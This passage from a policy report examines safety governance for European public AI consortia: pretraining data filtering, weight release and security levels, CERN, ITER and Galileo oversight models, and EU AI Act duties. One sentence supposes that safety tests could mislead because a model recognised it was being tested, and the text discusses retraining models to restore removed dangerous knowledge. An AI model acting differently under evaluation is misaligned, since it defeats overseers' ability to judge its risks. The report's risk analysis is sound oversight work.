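A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. When later trained on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, they resisted relearning the subject far better than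 models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

Filtering also added less than 1% to the training compute in that study. The filter processes each document once, whatever the model's size, while the compute needed to train on a document grows with the number of weights. The same filter would therefore add less than 0.1% for a model the size of Apertus.

But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of those models' training data, so a well-funded group could try much harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. And because the models were small, the experiment can't show whether a much larger one would infer the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

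Other results have been more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reduced a model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further on sequences from 110 human viruses.

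Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. It would be hard to use against hacking, because most of the relevant skill is ordinary programming, which every developer wants its model to learn.

Filtering the training data is also hard to reconcile with publishing everything. If a consortium releases its filter so that others can reproduce the data, someone can run it on the public web and keep the texts it rejects, which are a ready-made dataset for training the removed knowledge back into a model. The consortium could describe the filter in general terms, let outside experts check it, and keep the exact version private. This would make the corpus slightly less reproducible, which seems a minor loss.

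### Whether to release the weights

The public pays for these models, so it has a good claim to use them. Open weights let a country keep running a model if the consortium breaks up, and let a university adapt it to a language the partners neglected. They also let outsiders check the developer's claims. Much safety research, including tests of how to remove safeguards, depends on access to the weights. EU law exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

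A developer can't take back an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. Foreign competitors can also use the model for free, which may bother the governments that paid for it. CFG argues that the laboratory that became EFAI should do security-sensitive and dual-use research in-house. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a similar division for a CERN for AI, with one track that collaborates openly with universities and companies and another that works confidentially.

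The case for openness is stronger for the models that consortia are building now. OpenEuroLLM's and EUROPA's models are unlikely to outperform the open-weight models that anyone can already download, so withholding them would deprive European users of some benefit while doing almost nothing to prevent misuse.

There are two reasons not to apply this argument automatically. First, if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger grows without anyone having decided to accept it. Second, European models may add abilities in particular languages. A model that writes unusually good Maltese could help a fraudster in Malta even if it is mediocre at everything else, and its safeguards may have been tested less in Maltese than in English.

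EFAI could face a harder choice about whether to publish its weights, because its planned compute is more than ten times EUROPA's. If its models matched the leading closed ones, publishing the weights would give misusers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Keeping the weights secure

Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, define five security levels for weights by the attackers that each should stop:

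| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
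| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The report advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and plan for theft by employees. Staff who need the model for experiments should use it through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. Higher security levels also require chips that keep the weights encrypted during use, and networks with no outside connections. In 2024 the report judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take about five years and require help from governments.

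Academic supercomputers are built to let thousands of researchers from many institutions log in remotely, run their own software and share storage. In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to get into several European machines, and at some sites they mined cryptocurrency. Edinburgh, the Jülich research centre and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre all had to shut users out. Jülich now runs JUPITER, and the Swiss centre later trained Apertus. Many centres have since made logins safer, but the attack required far fewer resources than a state has.

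Working with many partners makes this worse. A project that trains on four supercomputers may keep weights at all four, and the software saves a new full copy every few hours or days. Administrators at each centre can usually read everything on the machine. Universities in different countries also vet staff differently, or not at all. OpenEuroLLM's plan makes datasets on EuroHPC machines readable by every user. This is a good way to share data, but the same setting on a folder of unreleased weights would give thousands of people access to them.

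Suppose each of 20 partners holds a copy and has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

With copies at only two sites, it would be about 4%. The 2% is only an illustration, but having fewer copies helps whatever the true figure is. A partner can work on the model without its own copy if it can run experiments at a centre that has one.

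A consortium should therefore choose its security level before training, according to what the tests might find. It may expect a harmless model that needs only SL2. If the tests then show that the model can give serious help with weapons, the consortium would want SL4, but it couldn't be sure that nobody had already taken a copy.

### Options between open and closed

The simplest option is a waiting period. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* sets the same date, 31 January 2028, for the final models and the report on their evaluation. If the evaluators find a problem in the last weeks, they will have to ask for a delay just as the grant ends. Finishing the models two months earlier would give them time. OpenEuroLLM already asks partners to give one another 30 days' notice before publishing, to check for conflicts over intellectual property or confidentiality. It could add safety to that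 check.

During a waiting period, a consortium can still let people use the model through its own interface. A few hundred testers would need very little computing power.

Researchers often need more than this, because they want to examine the weights or train the model further. Sending them copies is risky. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A consortium has a better option, because its members already run supercomputers that outside researchers use. It could keep the weights at one centre and let approved researchers run their experiments there, as physicists do at CERN. The centre would check that the results they take home don't include the weights.

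In a staged release, a developer releases a weaker model first, then stronger ones if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes between February and November 2019. A consortium that trains small models before large ones could do the same, though misuse may take longer to appear than the partners are willing to wait. It would help to write down in advance which test results would stop the next release.

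A consortium could also offer two versions of a model. The public would get the weights of a version trained on filtered data, while approved laboratories working on vaccines or disease could use an unfiltered version at a secure centre. This is close to Galileo's arrangement. Training a large model twice would be too expensive, but the partners could train the filtered model first and then continue training a copy on the withheld texts.

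Governments may object to keeping the weights in one country, since one reason for joining was to avoid depending on someone else. The consortium could store encrypted copies in several countries and split the key between members so that, for example, any five of seven could unlock the model together. This would prevent any single government from publishing the weights and any host from cutting the others off. The split key protects only stored copies. The weights have to be decrypted to run the model, so the data centre that runs it still has to be secure.

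## Who can stop a public project on safety grounds

Splitting the key to a model's weights among the partners would stop one government from publishing the model alone. But if all the partners wanted to go ahead with a dangerous model, somebody else would need the power to stop them. Among existing multinational projects, CERN assessed the safety of its own accelerator, Galileo has a security board inside the programme, and ITER has to obey the French nuclear regulator.

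### CERN's reviews of its own collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists had discussed several ways this might happen. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. A collision might also set off a bubble of more stable vacuum that would expand at the speed of light.

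A panel published a safety report in 2003 at the request of CERN's management, which later commissioned an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), confirmed the panel's conclusion that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Both reviews relied on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. A cosmic ray of at least 10^17 electronvolts releases as much energy when it hits the atmosphere as two LHC protons do when they meet head-on. About 5 × 10^-14 of these arrive per square centimetre per second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds gives the number so far:

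5 × 10^-14 × 5 × 10^18 × 1.4 × 10^17 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22

Physicists expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its lifetime. By that measure, natural collisions on the Earth have already matched the output of roughly a hundred thousand LHCs. Those on the Sun, which has a much larger surface, have matched about a billion.

The simple version of this argument is incomplete. A cosmic ray hits a particle almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and could pass straight through the Earth. But the LHC's beams collide head-on, so a new object might be slow enough to stay.

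Ellis and colleagues expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has observed directly. They also argued that a stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if a cosmic ray had made it, and both still exist. A stable, neutral one might escape the Earth, but not a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. If such black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago.

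### The objection that CERN judged itself

Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at a Russian research institute. Their argument about black holes relied on a longer analysis that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had written with the American physicist Steven Giddings. They finished in June 2008, less than three months before CERN sent the first protons around the ring, and a finding that the collider was unsafe would have idled a machine that had cost billions.

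None of this makes the argument wrong. CERN could also point out that most people who understand such collisions work at places like CERN, that anyone could read the review, and that five outside physicists from the committee that advises the CERN Council had checked and endorsed it. But CERN chose the reviewers and would have decided what to do if they had found a problem.

Two private opponents of the LHC, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, tried to get a court to decide instead. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), they sued in Hawaii, naming CERN and several American bodies as defendants. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), they tried to use an American law on environmental reviews against CERN. The judge accepted that scientists disagreed about what the collider might do, but dismissed the case because the court had no jurisdiction.

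Wagner appealed and lost again in 2010. In the ruling, reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the court found that Wagner had not shown a credible threat of harm. It added that the US government did not control CERN, so an order against the government would not have stopped the collider.

A Swiss court dismissed another suit because treaties give CERN immunity from legal process in Switzerland. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its seat on the CERN Council to prevent full-power operation, but the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

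CERN's immunity is meant to keep any single member state from influencing the organisation directly, as Forkel-Wirth (2016) explained in a lecture on radiation protection at CERN. Without it, a judge in Geneva could shut down a laboratory that more than 20 countries pay for. But the immunity also meant that no court examined whether CERN's safety argument was good enough. An AI consortium that became a treaty organisation might get the same immunity, and its founders would need to decide whether it should cover safety disputes.

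### Why a very low risk estimate is not enough

A group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute raised a more general problem. A safety report can tell readers how likely a catastrophe is only if the report's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that readers should care about is then

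P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the reported risk multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so readers give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even with a flaw, they think disaster is unlikely, and put that at one in a thousand too:

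10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if further work lowered the report's own estimate to zero, the total would hardly change. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 6,500 expected deaths, compared with 6.5 at the reported risk.

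One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics papers may be more reliable, but physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one of the bomb's materials.

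The safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, had a flaw too. One analysis had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10^-9 a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are.

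Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below 10^-12 a year. Experts had missed a real flaw, but it did not make the collider more dangerous. The episode supports a fairly high value for P(not A) and a low one for P(X|not A).

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable loss. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They found no good reason to assume it was that low and wanted people from outside physics to study the question before CERN relied on its report.

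### How well CERN's case survives

CERN's best defence against this criticism is that it had more than one argument. If the theory of evaporation is wrong, the argument about electric charge still applies, and if that fails too, there is still the argument about dense stars. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that the combination is much stronger than any single argument.

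The three arguments are only partly independent. The same few people assembled them, and a shared mistaken assumption would weaken them all. Outside reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake, so they can reduce the risk of error even if the insiders are completely honest.

Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. A number that small is nearly useless, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is so much larger.

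CERN could have made a stronger case that catastrophe was unlikely even if its safety argument was flawed. Most errors in a safety argument don't make the machine any more dangerous, as happened with RHIC. The cosmic-ray argument also depends less on theoretical details than most, because it starts from events that have already happened. Starting the LHC was probably reasonable on this evidence. But a second team of outside critics, paid to look for ways the collider could be dangerous, would have cost almost nothing compared with the machine. Ord and colleagues recommend such a team for any risk of this kind.

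One objection to their argument is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody has a plausible explanation of how dropping a pencil could do that, so refusing to drop it seems just as dangerous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed risks are far from tiny.

A flawed argument can matter for ordinary AI risks too. Suppose testers put the chance that a model will enable a serious attack at 0.1%. There is a 5% chance that their tests were misleading, perhaps because the model recognised them, and in that case the chance of an attack is 10%. The total is

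0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, six times the testers' figure. The inputs are invented, but a consortium that wanted to reduce this risk would gain more from having somebody else check the tests than from running the same tests again.

AI developers also have no evidence as good as cosmic rays. The closest is the record of similar models already in use. If several open-weight models with the same abilities have been online for a year without serious harm, another is probably safe too. This argument works well for EUROPA and OpenEuroLLM, whose models are unlikely to be new in most respects. But it has the same kind of gap as the simple cosmic-ray argument, because a new model may differ in the one way that matters. It also fails for a model more capable than all the others.

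### Galileo's Security Accreditation Board

Galileo's satellites and ground stations need permission before they operate, and the people who manage the programme can't grant it. *How the EU Member States accreditors are addressing the EU Space Programme* (Bertrand, 2024) explains that EU legislators created the Security Accreditation Board for Galileo in 2010. The board now covers all parts of the EU's space programme.

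Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/696* (2021), the board approves satellite launches and authorises the operation of systems and ground stations. Each member state has a representative on the board. The representatives try to reach consensus, and otherwise vote by qualified majority, normally under the same population rule that EuroHPC uses to choose host sites. The Commission, which is responsible for the programme, attends but has no vote.

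The board is part of the EU's space agency but doesn't take orders from the agency's director. According to EUSPA's *EU Space SAB*, the board has its own technical staff, who inspect sites and test systems by trying to break into them. They report only to the board's chair, who can also appoint them, so an engineer who finds a weakness shortly before a launch doesn't depend for a job on the person responsible for that launch. The board's rules of procedure also require declarations of interests.

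The board makes around 200 decisions a year, which suits AI much better than the pace of a council that meets twice a year. It can work this quickly because it follows a system from the design stage onwards, so it doesn't have to start from scratch when someone requests a launch.

The Galileo board's independence is still limited. The member states that sit on it also decide on Galileo's budget and want the system to work, although they generally send security specialists rather than the officials who negotiate the money. Much of the board's work is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it refuses approval. The board is also responsible only for protecting the system and its secrets from attack. A similar board for an AI consortium could decide whether a computing centre is secure enough to hold a model's weights, but it would need other experts and a wider mandate to decide whether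 the model was too dangerous to release.

### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an international organisation like CERN, but its members gave up part of their independence on safety. Article 14 of the founding agreement requires the project to follow the host country's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, according to ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*. Because France is the host, its nuclear safety authority, formerly called ASN, can refuse to let the seven members' reactor proceed.

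France authorised the construction of ITER in 2012. ASN (2013) then set technical conditions, including several "hold points". At a hold point, the builder may not start the next stage until it has submitted specified evidence and the regulator has agreed. One hold point came before assembly of the reactor's core.

ITER's core contains the vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel and keep radioactive material inside. Workers lower its nine sectors into a pit and weld them together. Perrier (2022), who was ITER's head of safety and quality, described the welding in *Tokamak assembly hold point* as a step that the project considers irreversible.

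ITER applied to start on 1 February 2021, and the regulator had a year to examine the file. A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) refused. Several of its reasons were connected:

- ITER's plans would expose the installation to more neutrons than the limit used in its design.
- The radiation maps did not properly account for materials that become radioactive over time, so they couldn't show that people in neighbouring rooms would be safe.
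- The shielding design was unfinished. More shielding would add weight, and ITER's calculations for the concrete slab under the reactor didn't yet include the latest weights. They also left out damage already found, including gaps between the slab and some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so ITER couldn't guarantee that its planned methods of welding and inspection would work.

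ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 on condition that ITER check the loads before installing the equipment. It now enforced that condition. It also warned ITER not to do anything to the misshapen sectors that would be hard to undo, and suggested a thorough design review with outside help.

### What happened after the refusal

At first the refusal seemed to change little. Perrier wrote in February 2022 that it had not affected the schedule and ITER hoped to send the main answers by the summer. In May the project was able to lower the first sector into the pit because it was not yet welding.

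That autumn, ITER announced that it had also found stress corrosion in the thermal shields, which sit between the hot vessel and the very cold magnets. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe run across these shields, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* (2022). ASN also criticised a "lack of safety culture" in the project's handling of some manufacturing defects, including incorrect dimensions.

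In 2023 ITER stopped work on the core, lifted the first sector out of the pit and began planning repairs. It could remove the sector because nobody had yet welded it to its neighbour. The hold also protected the project from the corrosion, which the regulator, ASN, had not listed among the reasons in its letter. ITER might have found the corrosion in time anyway, since welding was still some months away when ASN refused to lift the hold. But without the hold, managers who were already years behind schedule would have had a strong reason to hurry.

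The defects themselves caused most of the delay that followed, and ITER would have had to repair them under any regulator. The cost of ASN's other demands is harder to estimate. The project had to do more modelling and redesign at the members' expense, not ASN's. A regulator in this position has little reason to rush and may give too little weight to the harm from delay.

ITER argued that it couldn't prove the safety of its whole programme in advance, because it would learn some of the necessary facts only from the first experiments. It proposed to make the safety case in stages, using the results of each phase to justify the next. ASN considered this appropriate for an exploratory machine but warned of the industrial risk that ITER might build and run the first stages and then fail to show that the later ones were safe.

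Any consortium that trains models in steps, from small to large, also risks paying for a large model that it is then not allowed to release. Working in steps makes sense because tests on a small model give some evidence about a larger one, but the partners have to accept the remaining risk.

In January 2025 France merged ASN with most of the public institute that had supplied its technical experts. The new authority, ASNR, agreed in April 2026 to stop treating the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, because magnetic forces, not coolant pressure, determine its design. ITER Organization welcomed this in *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* as a step towards rules that suit fusion. But ASNR kept the hold point and told ITER to include the vessel's safety requirements in its answers (ASNR, 2026).

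ITER has since placed the repaired sectors quickly. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth was in the pit, almost six months ahead of schedule, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported the seventh in November. ASNR, the regulator, says ITER still needs its consent to weld the vessel, and ITER planned to apply again in 2026. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, lists renewed trust with the regulator among the reforms behind the project's better performance.

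### CERN's radiation agreement

CERN produces radiation, and its tunnels run under the French–Swiss border. Until 2011, France and Switzerland supervised it under separate agreements, so different rules could apply to different parts of the same machine. In November 2010, CERN, France and Switzerland signed an agreement that gave the two countries their first common legal basis for oversight, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010).

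Under the text CERN (2010) put to its Council, CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities then certify that these protect people as well as national law would. The three parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities visit the site on dates agreed with CERN, with extra visits if necessary. CERN must answer their observations and requests and report significant incidents immediately.

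The authorities have less power at CERN than at ITER. CERN is not one of France's "basic nuclear installations", the legal category that subjects ITER to hold points (Roy, 2007, *Licensing procedure for LHC*). Under their agreement with CERN, France and Switzerland may each take "appropriate measures" if they believe their security is at risk, which can include asking CERN to suspend operations. The agreement does not explicitly require CERN to comply. Disputes about it go to the president of the CERN Council and, if that fails, to a single arbitrator.

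This lighter arrangement is defensible because an accelerator's beam stops when someone switches the machine off, whereas ITER will hold large quantities of tritium, a radioactive gas. It also gives two countries one set of rules without subjecting either to the other's law, which could appeal to a consortium with computing centres in several states. But it works only as long as CERN wants to cooperate. It also would not have settled the dispute over black holes, because it covers radiation and the safe operation of the facilities, not speculative physics.

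### What makes a veto real

ASN could stop ITER because the members had accepted French law before construction began. They would now have to amend a treaty to remove that power, so a majority on the ITER Council can't overrule a refusal. Critics of CERN's LHC had no comparable legal power. Most AI consortia have safety checks no stronger than CERN's. The EU's AI Office has some powers over models on the market, but a training run doesn't need a license.

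ASN's legal power would have been little use without people who could check the calculations. Its engineers, and experts at a public institute that supported it, could work out how a change in shielding would affect the load on the concrete. Galileo's board has its own inspectors. An AI reviewer would need staff who can run dangerous-capability tests, retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and read the training logs. It would also need a reserved share of computing time, because a reviewer who has to ask the project for GPUs can't run many tests that the project doesn't want run.

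The regulator's budget also did not depend on ITER's progress, and it had no factories or contracts to bargain for. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, its successor is an independent administrative authority. This separation was important because France had much to gain from a reactor on its soil. It is hard to imagine the refusal in ITER's case coming out of a negotiation like Galileo's in 2005, where governments traded control centres for company shares. Private labs also have internal safety bodies, but the company that wants to release the model pays their members.

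Timing also mattered, because ITER had to supply the evidence before a particular step, and ASN didn't have to prove that the project was dangerous to stop it. When the year ended without enough evidence, ASN did not let it proceed. By contrast, a grant consortium's schedule continues unless enough partners vote to change it.

A consortium could put similar hold points into a training project, with each one just before a step that is expensive or impossible to reverse:

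| Hold point | Comparable step at ITER | Evidence the reviewer would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the full training run | Pouring the concrete slab | Tests of smaller models, a check of the data filter, and security good enough for the worst plausible result |
| At fixed amounts of training compute | Lowering a sector into the pit | Dangerous-capability tests on a saved checkpoint |
| Before weights go to another centre | None | An inspection of that centre's security |
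| Before outside users or other software get access | The first experiments at low power | Tests of the finished model, with and without its safeguards |
| Before publishing the weights | Welding the vessel | Tests of what misusers could retrain the model to do, in all its main languages, checked by an outside team |

The last hold point is the most important, since the partners can still lock up or delete a model they have trained but not published. The earlier ones are easier to pass and mainly prevent the project from finishing with a model it can't release. They also keep the reviewers informed, so the final decision doesn't take a year, as it could at ITER.

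A two-week hold that leaves 4,096 GPUs idle would waste $2 million to $4 million at the usual rental prices, and 1.4% of the computing time EFAI expects in a year. If everyone knows the dates in advance, the computing centre can avoid most of this waste by giving the GPUs to other users while the reviewers work. An unplanned stop wastes more, but the reviewer should still have the power to order one.

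EFAI could still adopt such an arrangement because its statutes have not yet been approved. Its seven founders could name an outside body that must consent to any release, much as ITER's members gave an outside body power over their project when they accepted French law. The founders would find this easier to agree on now than in a few years, when the model is finished and each government knows what it would lose if the body refused.

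## What European law requires of a publicly funded model developer

EU law lets developers publish a foundation model without asking permission, so if EFAI's founders want an outside body to approve releases, they will have to create that rule themselves. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required public developers as well as companies to document each model and, if it is powerful enough, test it and report on its risks. The European Commission's AI Office can intervene if a developer neglects these duties.

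### Which models the law covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. OpenEuroLLM's small test models, at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, are below this threshold, while Domyn Edge, at 3 × 10^23, is above it. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, which has 9 billion weights, would exceed the threshold after about 1.9 trillion training tokens. It probably has, since the project trained some of its much smaller test models on 4 trillion tokens.

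The Commission first proposed a lower threshold. It raised the figure because its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research, and it didn't think these examples represented the models the Act should cover.

A large model is not general-purpose if it can only forecast the weather, and a small one may be if it is unusually versatile. This could affect EFAI, whose research interests include robots and world models. A model that generates video from text would meet the Commission's criterion, but one that only steers a robot might not.

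### Who is responsible when twenty partners build one model

The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not users pay. Public authorities and universities can be providers. If a consortium uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the site does not become the provider.

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission considers the provider to be "usually the coordinator", though it may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. This suggests that the provider is Charles University for OpenEuroLLM and Domyn for EUROPA. EFAI's planned legal form would make it a separate legal entity, so it would presumably be the provider of any model it released under its name.

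A coordinator can therefore be responsible for work it doesn't control. Charles University would have to answer for data that one partner cleaned and tests that another ran. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and €15 million is 40% of OpenEuroLLM's budget. Although the Commission would be unlikely to fine a university that much for late paperwork, a careful coordinator would still want the consortium agreement to require partners to hand over their records, and to let the coordinator hold back a release until they do. That clause would also give the consortium a single organisation that can delay publication, which grant consortia usually lack.

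If a consortium exists only as a set of contracts, treating it as the provider would work poorly because the AI Office would have nobody to fine. Treating the coordinator as the provider would avoid this problem, and because the coordinator outlasts the grant, somebody would still be responsible for a fault found later.

Partners may want to adapt the finished model for their own country. In the Commission's view, an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold for the modification at a third of the compute used to build the original. For a model like Apertus that would be about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than most adaptations need. But if a partner adapts the model on the provider's behalf, the result counts as the same model and the provider stays responsible for it. The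 partners should therefore record which national versions the consortium commissioned and which are a member's own project.

### When the research exemption ends

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Most consortia lose these exemptions when they publish the weights, because the Commission counts a model's first upload to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing it on the market.

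A university consortium could also argue that its work is not commercial. Legally, a developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product law, non-profits can act commercially, depending on how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. A research group that posts one experimental model alongside a paper might be able to show that its activity is not commercial. The argument would be much weaker for OpenEuroLLM or EUROPA, since both exist partly to supply European companies.

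A research-only licence would strengthen the case for the research exemption, but the model would lose the separate exemption for open-source models, because the Commission does not accept such licences as open source. Companies also couldn't use the model, which would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

Developers of very large models can have legal duties even before release. A developer that expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. The Commission wants developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, and expects them to assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of that run. These duties are hard to reconcile with the exemption for research before release, and the Court of Justice may have to decide how far the exemption extends. Until then, a consortium that intends to publish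 such a model would be unwise to rely on it.

### What open-source developers can skip

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
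| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models saves OpenEuroLLM less work than it would save a secretive company, because the consortium already plans to publish most of what the documentation would contain. The exemption is more useful to the Swiss developers of Apertus, who would otherwise need a representative in the EU. Open-source developers still have copyright duties, because an open licence reveals little about the training data.

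To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, publish the weights with information on the model's design and use, and not charge for access. Apache 2.0, the licence for Apertus, meets the licence conditions. The Commission states that a licence may require only credit and that later versions carry similar terms, but it also allows proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. The ban on giving medical advice in BLOOM's licence may be too broad to qualify as such a restriction.

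The Commission also lets developers check who is downloading a model, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A consortium that gave its weights only to firms from the countries that funded it would probably lose the exemption. Domyn could sell optional support for EUROPA, but it couldn't let universities use the model for free while charging companies.

The Act exempts open-source models from some transparency duties because publishing the weights and design already provides considerable transparency. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer, and the weights alone do not show which tests the developer ran or which risks it decided to accept.

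### Which side of the threshold EUROPA falls on

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Take a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is three times the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size might send each token through only 30 billion weights:

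6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The second model is well below the threshold, although both models have 500 billion weights and were trained on the same amount of text. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that uses all the weights, but only for dense models. For other designs, a developer can count the operations the model actually performs, or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and average utilisation.

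The duties that apply to EUROPA will therefore depend on its final design. The Commission's announcement of the winner does not give the number of training tokens or how many weights each token will use. If the model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would cross the threshold if each token used more than about 167 billion weights, and with 40 trillion tokens, it would do so at about 42 billion.

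EUROPA's full share of EuroHPC is roughly 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the threshold. Some of this will go on experiments, so a model trained only with the prize would probably stay below the threshold. If Domyn added much computing time from its own Colosseum machine, the total could easily exceed it.

The developer must count the compute used for the main training run, for fine-tuning, and for generating private synthetic data, including samples it throws away. If EUROPA started from the weights of Domyn's earlier 355-billion-parameter model, the compute used to produce those weights would count too. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

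Developers can also leave out the compute that trained a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach their own. A small model taught this way can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

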